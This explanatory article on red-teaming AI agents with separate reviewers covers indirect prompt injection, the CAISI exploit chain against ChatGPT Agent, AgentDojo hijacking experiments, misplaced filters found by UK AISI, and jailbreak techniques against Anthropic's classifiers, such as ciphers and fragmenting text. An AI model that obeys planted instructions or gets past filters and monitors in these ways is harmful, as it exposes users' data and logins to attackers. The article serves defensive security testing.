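# Red-teaming AI agent systems with separate reviewers

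## What a separate reviewer of an agent system does

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its failures before anyone else does. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy. Computer security practitioners adopted the term, and AI developers later did too.

An agent system is a language model that takes actions through tools (such as a mail program, a file store or a command line), together with the code, permissions and guards around it. A guard is any part meant to stop a harmful input, action or output, such as a filter, a permission check, a sandbox that limits what the agent's code can access, or a second model that reviews the first. The builder is the person, team or model that designed or wrote the system. A separate reviewer did not help build the system and does not share the builder's working context.

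Security rules have long been based on the assumption that separate reviewers find things builders miss. STIG Viewer's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team* reproduces an entry from the US government's catalogue of security controls that calls for testers with no conflict of interest over developing, operating or managing the system. NASA's *SWE-141*, part of the agency's software handbook, requires independent review for the agency's largest and riskiest projects, including human spaceflight. It is harder to say how much the separateness itself contributes, because outsiders often also have more attack skill, different tools and time dedicated to the review.

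### An office assistant and its guards

A company might give its office staff an assistant that reads email and files, calls tools and sends messages. An employee asks it to find the printing firm's latest invoice and forward it to accounts. The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so it writes a request to a search tool. Ordinary code runs the search and adds the text of the matching emails to the model's input. The model then writes a second request, to send a message with the invoice attached, and the code sends it. Finally, the model reports to the employee that the job is done.

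Anyone can send an email, so one of the matching emails could contain a sentence telling the assistant to send other files to an outside address. The user's request and the stranger's sentence both reach the model as text, and the model may act on either. This is called agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

Guards can be placed at four points on this route. A filter on the user's message can catch an employee who asks for something forbidden, but the stranger's email does not pass through it. A filter on tool results checks the email before the model reads it. A check on the proposed action runs after the model asks to send something and before the code sends it, and a check on the output covers the reply to the user. The guard in *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts traffic at all four points and when a new tool registers with the agent. A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of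 Agentic AI* (2026), adds the agent's stored memory to the inputs that need checking. It also compares guards on inputs with guards on actions. Input guards miss some attacks and block some harmless text. Action guards can stop an attack that looked harmless on its way in, but they have to wait for the model's output and they use more computing time.

Guards also differ in how they decide. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes "neural" guards, usually a second model that judges whether something looks dangerous, from "symbolic" guards, which apply fixed rules. For the office assistant, a fixed rule might be that no attachment goes to an address outside the company. Such a rule always holds in the case it covers but does nothing in other cases. A judging model can cover far more cases, though it will sometimes be wrong, and its performance depends partly on its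 training. According to *AgentRedBench* (2026), the developers of four established guard systems, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, trained them on chat-style data and not on tool output, which is where the stranger's sentence arrives. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) stress in *guardscope* that either kind of guard can check only what passes through the point where it is placed.

### From scope to retest

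The reviewer and the company first agree on the scope of the test. On the legal-commentary site Mondaq, one team that tests similar agents says it begins by settling the test accounts, the operating environment, the data testers may open, the actions they may not take, the conditions under which they stop, and whom to tell if they find something urgent. For the office assistant, the agreement might let the reviewer send hostile emails to a test mailbox but forbid any contact with real staff mail. If the agreement leaves out the file store, the company can't learn from a clean report whether the assistant handles files safely.

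The next step is to decide how much access the reviewer gets. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes between external testing, which is done from outside the organisation's defences, and internal testing, where the reviewer starts with some of an insider's access and information. When the same people do both, they usually do the external test first, because inside knowledge would spoil it. Reviewers may also receive the code and design documents. AI developers can give reviewers even more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering outside assessors saved versions of its models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible.

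A related choice is whether to tell the organisation's technical staff about a test. According to NIST's guide, a covert test gives a better picture of everyday security because staff are not on alert. But it costs more and finds fewer weaknesses, because its purpose is to show what damage an intruder could do rather than to list every way in.

The reviewer begins the attack by mapping what the agent can do. The testers on Mondaq report that an agent can often do more than its product team believes, because a convenience feature, such as letting the agent inspect files, has turned into a general way of running commands. The reviewer then tries to get the agent to carry out a harmful action, and follows that action to the end. A summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's August 2025 guide, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, describes this as the main difference from testing a chatbot, where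 the tester can stop at the model's reply. With the office assistant, whether the message was sent matters more than whether the model wrote something worrying.

Each finding in the reviewer's report describes one weakness, with its location, type and severity, and ideally enough evidence for the builder to reproduce it. Reports often also give an attack success rate, but that number means little unless readers know whether it is per attempt or per series of attempts. If a hostile email hijacks the assistant in 1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

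The Alliance's four phases are preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. After the report, the builder has to fix the weaknesses, and someone has to check the fixes. Vectra AI's *AI red teaming explained*, a security vendor's page, includes retesting among its stages. The fix is new work by the same builder, and is as prone to oversights as the original. A reviewer who repeats the old attack will learn only whether the builder has blocked that attack, so the reviewer has to try new attacks to find out whether the weakness is gone.

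The most common commercial form of this review is the penetration test, an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a running system that ends in a report of findings. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* gives the federal description of the method, which measures a system's resistance within set limits of time, resources and skill. A clean result therefore means only that those particular testers found no problems in the time they had.

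### Independent of what?

A reviewer can differ from the builder in context, identity, employer, incentives and the evidence used. Most real arrangements have only some of these differences, though people tend to treat them as one property.

A model, unlike a person, can easily review its own work without remembering how it produced it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes fresh-session review, in which the same model reviews the work in a new session without the conversation that produced it, from cross-model review, in which a different model does. A fresh session removes the context but leaves the model's training and any blind spots that came with it. Song adds that even a different model may share training data with the first or make related errors. Song also considers separately whether the reviewer remembers earlier rounds of review, whether it is subordinate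 to the model that did the work, and whether it sees the original requirements.

The standard scheme for human teams is older. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written about the Space Shuttle's software, calls for technical independence (reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem), managerial independence (reviewers choose what to test, how and when) and financial independence (the developers do not control the review budget). NASA's handbook still uses these three categories. Shuttle-era examples show that knowing who employs the reviewers is not enough to judge their independence. On the Trident submarine programme, one Navy laboratory wrote the software and another reviewed it, which the National Academies count as full independence although both belonged to the Navy. A safety office at the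 Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but drew part of its money for this work from the programme it was checking. In other large programmes, a separate company did the review, but the organisation that ran the development directed and funded that work.

Reviewers can also have incentives that don't appear on an organisation chart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. It proposes public registers of conflicts of interest, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditor and audited company.

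Even when reviewers have a different employer, the builder may decide much of what they can find out. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors from one of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work exist yet. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish free judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional means to keep going, and argue that none can replace another. Across twelve African evaluation projects,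 they found that teams who controlled an evaluation's design but not its infrastructure never got beyond partial independence.

The kind of evidence used is the one part of a review that builders can change without bringing in anyone else. NIST contrasts examination, which means reading policies, diagrams, configurations and logs, with testing, which means working on the live system. A reviewer who only reads the design document for the office assistant may accept its claim that all outgoing mail passes a check, while a reviewer or builder who sends mail through the system can find out whether it does. Testing is less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration, and NIST suggests combining the two.

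Putting more distance between reviewers and developers can have drawbacks. The National Academies report that, in the US Air Force's experience, the farther a review team was from the developers, the later its findings reached them. An outside team also has to spend part of a short engagement learning a system that an internal team already knows.

### Why builders might miss failures

There are at least four candidate explanations. They are hypotheses, and each would leave different traces in a real case.

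- Builders test the paths they designed. The office assistant's builder checks that the filter catches a bad instruction in an email, because email is where the builder expected one, and never tries a calendar invitation. If this is the main cause, the missed failures should lie on routes that the builder's tests do not visit, and a newcomer without unusual skill should find many of them.
- Builders share the assumptions behind the code. The National Academies warn that an internal review team, steeped in the same company culture, is prone to errors of omission, and that tools shared with the developers can mask faults. On this account a fresh session of the same model should overlook much of what the builder overlooked, and a different model or an outside team should do better.
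- Builders judge their own work kindly. NASA's handbook gives conflicts of interest and unintentional bias as reasons for independent review. Here the trace would be a weakness that the builder had noticed, or easily could have, and had rated as harmless.
- Builders have less time or less attack skill. NIST points out that an organisation's own staff may know routine scanning without any training in penetration testing, while a real attacker can take as long as the job needs. If that explains most of the gap, separateness adds little, and an equally skilled insider with the same hours should find about as much.

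These benefits are difficult to tell apart because separate reviewers tend to bring several changes at once. NASA's reviewers found problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. NASA credits the combination of new methods of analysis, new tools and new perspectives. This is good evidence for bringing in outsiders, but it doesn't help much in determining which of the three mattered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, does list methodological independence and extra expertise as separate reasons for outside assessment.

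### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer finds a share *a* of the faults in a system and another finds a share *b*. The first misses 1 − *a*. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, both miss a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and together they find everything else:

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

The last term, *ab*, is the overlap, which would otherwise count twice.

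Say someone plants 20 faults in a copy of the office assistant, so the true total is known. Reviewer A finds 10 of them and reviewer B finds 8, which makes *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. If they miss faults independently, they should together find 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7 of the faults, or 14, with 4 found by both. If they tend to overlook the same things, the overlap grows. If both find the same 7 faults, they find only 11 in total, and if A has already found everything B finds, the total stays at 10. Song measured combined totals for a pair of reviewing models that were below the figure expected from independent misses.

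Correlated misses don't prove that two reviewers share a blind spot, because some faults may be hard for both to find. Suppose 10 of the 20 faults are easy to find and 10 are hard. A finds 8 easy faults and 2 hard ones, and B finds 7 and 1. If their misses are independent within each group, together they should find about 12 faults, rather than the 14 expected if their misses were independent across all 20.

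A company that hires B also pays for more hours, and A would probably have found more than 10 faults with those extra hours. If A alone would have found 11 and the pair finds 12, only one of the two extra faults comes from changing reviewers, and even that one may be due to B's skill.

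## The US government's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to take over a user's session in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July. CAISI is a unit of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

CAISI tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release, a confidential channel for results, and a waiver of the terms of service, which would otherwise forbid attempts to bypass a product's protections (NIST, 2026).

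### The exercise in order

ChatGPT Agent can operate a web browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and read a user's files in connected services such as Google Drive. Users can also log it into websites and leave it to work there, so anyone who takes over the session may be able to use those logins.

The main public account of the test is OpenAI's post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (12 September 2025). OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the agent, which helped the testers learn its architecture. They attacked the product after its release, so the flaws they found were in software that the public was already using.

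The two flaws were conventional software vulnerabilities of the sort that security testers look for in any program. OpenAI doesn't say what type either was. At first CAISI thought that other protections in the product's design made both useless to an attacker. On further analysis, the team found that it could bypass those protections by combining the two vulnerabilities with agent hijacking. The combined attack also bypassed several AI-based guards. It let an attacker remotely control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

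The chain worked about half the time, though OpenAI doesn't say how many trials that figure is based on or how much they varied. If attempts are independent, three attempts give an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success.

CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI, so the only public evidence that the fix works is OpenAI's own statement.

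Sources differ on who at first believed the vulnerabilities were "useless". CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the belief to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI. CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post, so the post is the better source. CAISI's own short statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), adds no technical detail and refers readers to the companies' posts.

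According to OpenAI, the outside testers initially dismissed the flaws, then returned to them and corrected their mistake. OpenAI calls the vulnerabilities novel, which suggests that its engineers didn't know about them until CAISI's report. The case is therefore weaker evidence that builders judge their own work leniently than it would be if OpenAI's engineers had known about the flaws and dismissed them.

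### What OpenAI had tested itself

The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI released with the product, warns that hijacking could do more damage than in OpenAI's earlier products because the agent has more tools available at once. Before the release, OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions planted in web pages and then measured how often it did so. The table gives the share of cases in which the model resisted, with two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, for comparison.

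| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | no figure | no figure |
| Planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The 99.5 per cent figure comes from synthetic examples. Scores were lower in the visual browser tests, which OpenAI based on scenarios that red-teamers had found. In the last of these, the model failed to resist the attack in a third of cases. Compared with the o3 version of Operator, it did slightly worse on one kind of data theft and clearly worse on the other.

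These numbers cover the model alone. OpenAI had also added automated monitors and filters, limits on the terminal's network requests, and a mode that pauses work on sensitive sites when the user stops watching, and it had switched off the agent's memory. The agent was supposed to ask the user before taking certain actions. In OpenAI's tests, it did so 91 per cent of the time overall and at least 99.9 per cent for three critical kinds of action, such as financial transactions. But OpenAI doesn't report how often hijacking attempts succeed against all the safeguards combined. The closest figure is CAISI's 50 per cent, which is for a single attack that experts built for the purpose.

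OpenAI also had several outside cybersecurity organisations test the agent for prompt injection, while an internal team did the same with a focus on data extraction. The two flaws still reached the public after separate reviewers with security skills had worked on the product, so being separate and having those skills may not fully explain CAISI's success. OpenAI doesn't say why the flaws got through. The earlier reviewers' assignment may not have covered conventional vulnerabilities, or the flaws may have entered the code after they finished.

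The system card's cybersecurity chapter covers the harm the agent could do to other people's systems, not the product's own defences. OpenAI gave the agent hacking puzzles and two simulated networks to break into, and it couldn't complete either break-in unless the testers supplied part of the solution. CAISI nevertheless found the agent useful as an assistant when looking for flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself.

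The card contains no results from a conventional penetration test of the product. OpenAI may have run one and kept the results private, since its September post mentions internal security testing without describing it. The card mentions CAISI only for testing the safeguards against biological misuse, which it did with the UK AI Security Institute using queries that OpenAI supplied. In the July exercise, by contrast, CAISI's team looked for new vulnerabilities itself.

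### How a flaw can pass two specialist teams

Suppose the office assistant from the previous section runs its code in a closed workspace, and a software flaw lets any program in that workspace read stored logins. A conventional security tester finds the flaw and asks who could exploit it. Only the assistant can run programs there, and the assistant belongs to the company, so the tester rates the flaw as minor. Meanwhile an AI specialist discovers that a hostile email can make the assistant run a program of the attacker's choosing. The design document describes the workspace as containing nothing of value, so this finding gets a low rating too. Both testers have reasoned sensibly from what they knew, and each has relied on a protection that the other has just shown to be unsound. (The example is invented. OpenAI's account is too brief to show how closely it resembles the real chain.)

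Part of this problem is an old one that security researchers call the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into misusing its legitimate authority. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern case. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes attacks that combine prompt injection with familiar web flaws, including cross-site scripting (hostile code runs in a page the victim trusts), cross-site request forgery (the victim's browser sends a request the victim never intended) and SQL injection (hostile text becomes part of a database command). Traditional filters can miss these combined attacks because the harmful request comes from the AI system, which the rest of the software trusts.

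If the hijack works with probability *h*, and the software step then works with probability *s*, the two-step chain works with probability *h* × *s*. In the example, the conventional tester implicitly set *h* to zero and the AI specialist set *s* to zero, so both got a risk of zero. A builder can break the chain by reducing either probability to zero.

Eliminating *s* is usually much easier. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) points out that a small code change often repairs a conventional vulnerability, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. OpenAI doesn't say which part of CAISI's chain it repaired, but the one-day turnaround makes the software part more likely. If so, the agent may have remained as easy to hijack as before, and another software flaw could complete a new chain.

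Sinha and colleagues also give some evidence that the two kinds of tester rarely do each other's work. They draw on a review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red-teaming and 99 on AI red-teaming. None of the cyber papers noted an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system for vulnerabilities or exploiting a conventional vulnerability. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that AI red-teamers concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect how the model works inside an application. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, though, and commercial testers may mix the disciplines more than academics do.

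Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a specialism within cybersecurity. They acknowledge an opposing view that AI systems differ in kind from other software and need their own reporting centres and reward schemes for people who find flaws. On that view, borrowing the structure of cybersecurity too early could hold the new field back. The CAISI test supports merging the fields, at least for this class of flaw, since the team that found the chain had both kinds of expertise. A company might get some of the same benefit more cheaply if its AI red-teaming and cybersecurity teams showed each other the findings they had dismissed as harmless.

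SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that Zenity Labs, an outside security group, found a form of cross-site request forgery in a later OpenAI product, ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. The flaw was conventional, but it was serious because an attacker could gain a remotely controlled agent inside an organisation if one employee fell for a phishing message. OpenAI has since fixed it.

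### CAISI's earlier hijacking experiments

CAISI's staff already had experience testing agent hijacking. In January 2025 they published NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports experiments with AgentDojo, an open test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings where people might use an agent: an office workspace, travel, the chat service Slack and banking. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one planted in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

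The agents in CAISI's tests ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for it. They developed these on a random subset of the user tasks in the office setting, then measured them on held-back tasks to check that they worked beyond the examples used to develop them. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red-teamers had not written them for those settings.

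The model was the same in both measurements, so the existing attacks had badly understated how vulnerable it was. That is a strong argument for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular system under test. It is a much weaker argument for separate reviewers, because the researchers who wrote the original attacks were outsiders too. The second group did better because it tailored its attacks to the model, which Anthropic's own staff could also have done.

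CAISI also added malicious tasks that AgentDojo lacked: running an untrusted program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried them out. NIST notes that an attacker who can run a program on the user's machine may then be able to launch a traditional cyberattack. So six months before it tested ChatGPT Agent, CAISI was already considering how hijacking and conventional attacks connect.

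In another experiment, CAISI attempted attacks for five malicious tasks, 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent over all 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate would have exceeded 98 per cent after five attempts. The chances must have been very unequal, with some attacks succeeding easily and others failing however often the testers repeated them. The same could be true of the ChatGPT Agent chain, in which case the 87.5 per cent above is too high.

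The 57 per cent average also did not account for differences in harm. One of the five tasks was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious script. Both counted equally, although running the script could enable many further attacks and that task had a high success rate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so its 81 per cent shouldn't be read as an estimate for current ones. CAISI has since built its own imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of generated files, and written a program that automatically searches for effective attacks and measures how much effort each model takes to break. NIST says that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist adaptive attackers. CAISI has also helped to analyse a public competition, as NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*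 describes.

### Would an internal team have found the chain?

The ChatGPT Agent test had no control group, so nobody knows whether using separate reviewers made a difference. OpenAI doesn't report how many people CAISI assigned to the test or how long they spent on it. It also doesn't list what its internal testers found, so there is no way to tell how much their findings overlapped with CAISI's or whether they caught faults that CAISI missed.

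This account comes from OpenAI, whose product had the flaws. CAISI's agreements provide for confidential sharing of results, and OpenAI chose what to describe. Both sides had reason to publicise a successful collaboration, and a test that found nothing, or a flaw that took months to repair, might never have led to a blog post. But OpenAI had little reason to invent serious flaws in its own product, so the basic facts are probably right. Its remarks about how sophisticated an attacker would need to be deserve more caution.

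Better access can't explain why CAISI succeeded where OpenAI's staff had not, since the staff had at least as much access to their own product. Having a different employer wasn't enough either, because outside firms had already tested the agent. OpenAI credits the team's mixture of cybersecurity and machine-learning skills, and the AgentDojo results also suggest that skill and tailored effort mattered. Separateness may still have helped, because an outsider whose whole job is to break a product has more reason to return to an apparently useless flaw than an engineer with a release to finish. That is a guess about motives, though, and nothing in the post tests it.

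OpenAI could run the missing comparison on a future product. An internal team with the same mix of skills as CAISI's team would need to test the same version, with the same scope and number of hours, and neither team could see the other's findings until both had reported.

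## Filters in the wrong place, found by the UK AI Security Institute

A filter that recognises harmful content almost every time can still miss plenty of it if the content takes a route the filter doesn't cover. Suppose the office assistant has an excellent filter on incoming email, and the company later lets the assistant read calendar invitations too. The email filter never checks the invitations, so it can't catch hostile instructions that a stranger puts in one. This is a misplaced filter, meaning one that works on what it checks but isn't on every path that harmful content or actions can take.

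In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found faults of this kind in OpenAI's products. The general problem is much older than language models.

### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for systems that protect stored data. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of saving time by remembering an earlier decision, because the user's permissions may have changed since.

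Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also suggests why builders overlook such gaps. An unwanted path causes no trouble in normal use, because normal users have no reason to try it. The office assistant's staff could exchange invitations for months without noticing that nothing checks them. For a similar reason, Saltzer and Schroeder preferred rules that list what is allowed to rules that list what is forbidden. If an item is missing from the allowed list, a legitimate user is refused and complains, but if one is missing from the forbidden list, something gets through and probably nobody complains. A filter that blocks whatever it recognises as harmful is a rule that lists what is forbidden.

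The modern reference for software faults is the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its entry *CWE-424* covers products that fail to protect every path to a restricted function, and lists architecture and design as the stage at which the fault enters. A reviewer who reads only the filter's code may therefore find nothing wrong with it. The broader entry on incomplete mediation, *CWE-638*, describes a web developer who writes a separate check at each place where the program takes input, and who in a complex application "often misses a parameter here or a cookie there". MITRE recommends identifying every path to the sensitive resource and, if possible, sending them all through a single checking point. If a developer later adds calendar invitations to the office assistant, the check then applies without the developer having to remember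 it.

### Checking before decoding

A filter can also be on the right path but run too early. MITRE's *CWE-179* describes programs that check an input and then change it, so that dangerous content appears only after the check. The change is often decoding, or normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form. In the example in MITRE's *CWE-180*, a program accepts a file's address because it begins with the name of a permitted folder, and only then works out where the address leads, which can be outside that folder. The remedy is to decode and normalise the input before checking it, and never to decode it twice.

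Even a safety measure can cause the problem. In another of MITRE's examples, a script checks for a forbidden sequence of characters, then removes a different character as a precaution. Removing that character can join its neighbours into the forbidden sequence. MITRE expects checks that run too early to become more common as secure programming spreads, because they usually come from badly implemented defences.

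If the office assistant's filter scans attachments before other code unpacks them and extracts their text, it will detect nothing in the compressed data. The builder can fix this by running the filter on the extracted text instead.

The rule is much harder to follow when the language model does the decoding. A model can often read text in a cipher, or piece together a request scattered through a long document, and it does so after the input filter has finished. A builder can't first convert the input to a standard form, because no such form covers everything the model might understand. An output filter runs after the decoding, but by then the model may have disguised its answer.

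### What each of the office assistant's guards can check

The table lists the four positions for a guard in the office assistant and what a guard at each position receives, assuming it gets only the content at that position.

| Position | What the guard receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The employee's request | Emails, invitations and files that the tools fetch later |
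| Tool results | Text from each tool that the builder has connected to the guard | The employee's request, and text from any tool the builder forgot to connect |
| Proposed action | The tool, the recipient and the name of the attachment | The email that prompted the action, and anything the code does without a request from the model |
| Output | The assistant's reply to the employee | Messages that the assistant has already sent through a tool |

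A guard on the output might correctly approve the reply "I've forwarded the invoice" as harmless, even though the assistant has already sent the company's payroll to a stranger.

Suppose hostile text can reach the assistant by four paths: emails, invitations, shared files and web pages. A filter stops 95 per cent of the attacks that arrive by email, and nothing checks the other three paths. A tester who divides attacks equally among the paths will report that the filter stops about 24 per cent of them. A tester who sends 90 out of 100 attacks by email will report about 86 per cent, even though the filter stops none of the attacks that arrive by invitation.

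The overall figure is the sum of *w* × *b* over the four paths, where *w* is the share of all attacks that take a path and *b* is the share of those attacks that are stopped. The tester chooses the values of *w* in a test, but attackers choose them in real use, and an attacker who knows the system will put everything on the path with the lowest *b*. Raising the email filter to 99 per cent doesn't stop that attacker. Neither does installing the 95 per cent filter on two more paths, because the last path still has no filter, even though the average over equal numbers of attacks rises to 71 per cent. The average is more useful for judging protection against attackers who send the same hostile email to thousands of companies and don't care which of them have guards.

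Extra guards on the same path do stop more attacks. If two filters each miss 5 per cent of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.25 per cent get past both. MITRE recommends layers of protection against unguarded paths, but an extra layer on email won't stop attacks that arrive in invitations. A check on proposed actions is better because hostile text from any of the four sources has to lead to an action before a file can leave the company. This works only if the check covers every way of sending a file.

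### UK AISI's tests at OpenAI

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team of AI red-teaming and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. The attacker in these tests is therefore the user, whereas CAISI's exploit chain targeted the user.

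According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some protections removed. They could also read the reasoning OpenAI's monitoring models wrote before reaching a verdict. OpenAI switched off selected layers of protection and the system that bans suspicious accounts, and built special configurations when the testers' results showed they were needed.

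In repeated rounds, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it, with the two teams meeting roughly once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the faults were configuration vulnerabilities that let malicious content go in or come out without triggering moderation, OpenAI's automated checking of content. The filters were in the wrong place, so the quality of the moderation made no difference to that content.

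OpenAI groups its fixes into engineering changes to the product, changes to how it enforced its policies, and extra training for its classifiers, the models that label content as harmful or harmless. It responded to the configuration faults by changing the product's configuration. More training would not have fixed those faults, because even a better classifier can't judge content that doesn't reach it. OpenAI also measured its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, partly by hand and partly with automated tools, and improved the monitors.

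OpenAI doesn't say how many of the reports concerned configuration, which paths were open, or whether the faults were in the public product or only in prototypes. ChatGPT Agent's browser, terminal and connected services give it far more paths to cover than a chat window has, but OpenAI doesn't tie the faults to any of them. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the deep access but doesn't describe the findings, which are in the companies' posts.

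OpenAI reports that three other campaigns in the same period spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* describes one group of 16 researchers with relevant doctorates who submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Neither source shows whether anyone else had found the configuration faults, so we can't tell how much UK AISI added to what OpenAI would have learned anyway.

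*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong after the launch, made the fair complaint that outsiders couldn't tell how hard the next weaknesses would be to find, because OpenAI had fixed the ones red-teamers found. In a September post that partly answers this, OpenAI reports UK AISI's view that the whole system had become substantially stronger, and that by the end, developing universal attacks took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI gives no figures for either claim.

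### Why end-to-end tests find these faults

A component test passes content directly to a filter and measures how often the filter catches it. It does not test whether the content would reach the filter in the real product. If *c* is the share of harmful content that reaches the filter, and *r* is the share of that content the filter catches, the filter stops *c* × *r* of all harmful content. A component test measures only *r*. If *r* is 95 per cent and *c* is 50 per cent, the test result is 95 per cent, but the filter stops only 47.5 per cent of the harmful content in the product.

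According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, OpenAI reported that the model's training prevented bad answers to 88 per cent of the inputs in one test set and 97 per cent in another, and that the monitor scored 84 per cent on a third. The miss rates of the two layers can be multiplied only if the layers miss independently, on the same kind of request, and every exchange reaches the monitor. Under those conditions, miss rates of 12 and 16 per cent would mean that about 2 per cent of harmful requests succeed. If a configuration fault lets an exchange bypass the monitor, the applicable rate is 12 per cent.

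An end-to-end test starts with the finished product, as an attacker would, and ends when harmful content comes out or an action takes effect. The tester doesn't have to know where the filters are. OpenAI says UK AISI's end-to-end testing was especially beneficial, and gives the configuration faults as its example.

End-to-end tests can also miss faults in the monitor. If the model refuses a harmful request, the tester doesn't learn whether the monitor was connected or would have caught the answer. Any fault stays hidden until someone finds a way past the refusal. That is a good reason to give testers what UK AISI had, a model that rarely refuses and the ability to switch off one layer at a time, so they can see whether the next layer works on its own.

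The builder of the office assistant could run a simple version of this test without outsiders by making up a harmless phrase, setting the filter to flag it, and sending it through by email, invitation, shared file and web page. Any path on which the flag doesn't appear has no working filter. The test takes little attack skill, but someone has to list the paths, and a builder who has forgotten that the assistant reads invitations will leave them off the list. A separate reviewer who draws up the list from the running product, without looking at the builder's diagram, is more likely to include them.

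OpenAI's configuration faults fit the idea that builders test the paths they designed, but they don't prove it, because the specialists who found them had months to work and access to internal documents. Testing the idea would require reviewers with ordinary skills.

### Anthropic's classifiers

UK AISI and CAISI also tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks. Anthropic trains these models on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is harmful and permissible. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier that read only the user's input and another that read only the model's output.

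Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the government testers found before and after deployment and how Anthropic responded.

| Class of weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection against the classifiers | Patched |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to avoid detection | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
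| Ciphers and character substitutions | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Obfuscation, including harmful text split into harmless-looking fragments | Targeted improvements to the filters |
| Automated refinement of a weak jailbreak into a strong one | Work in progress in September 2025 |

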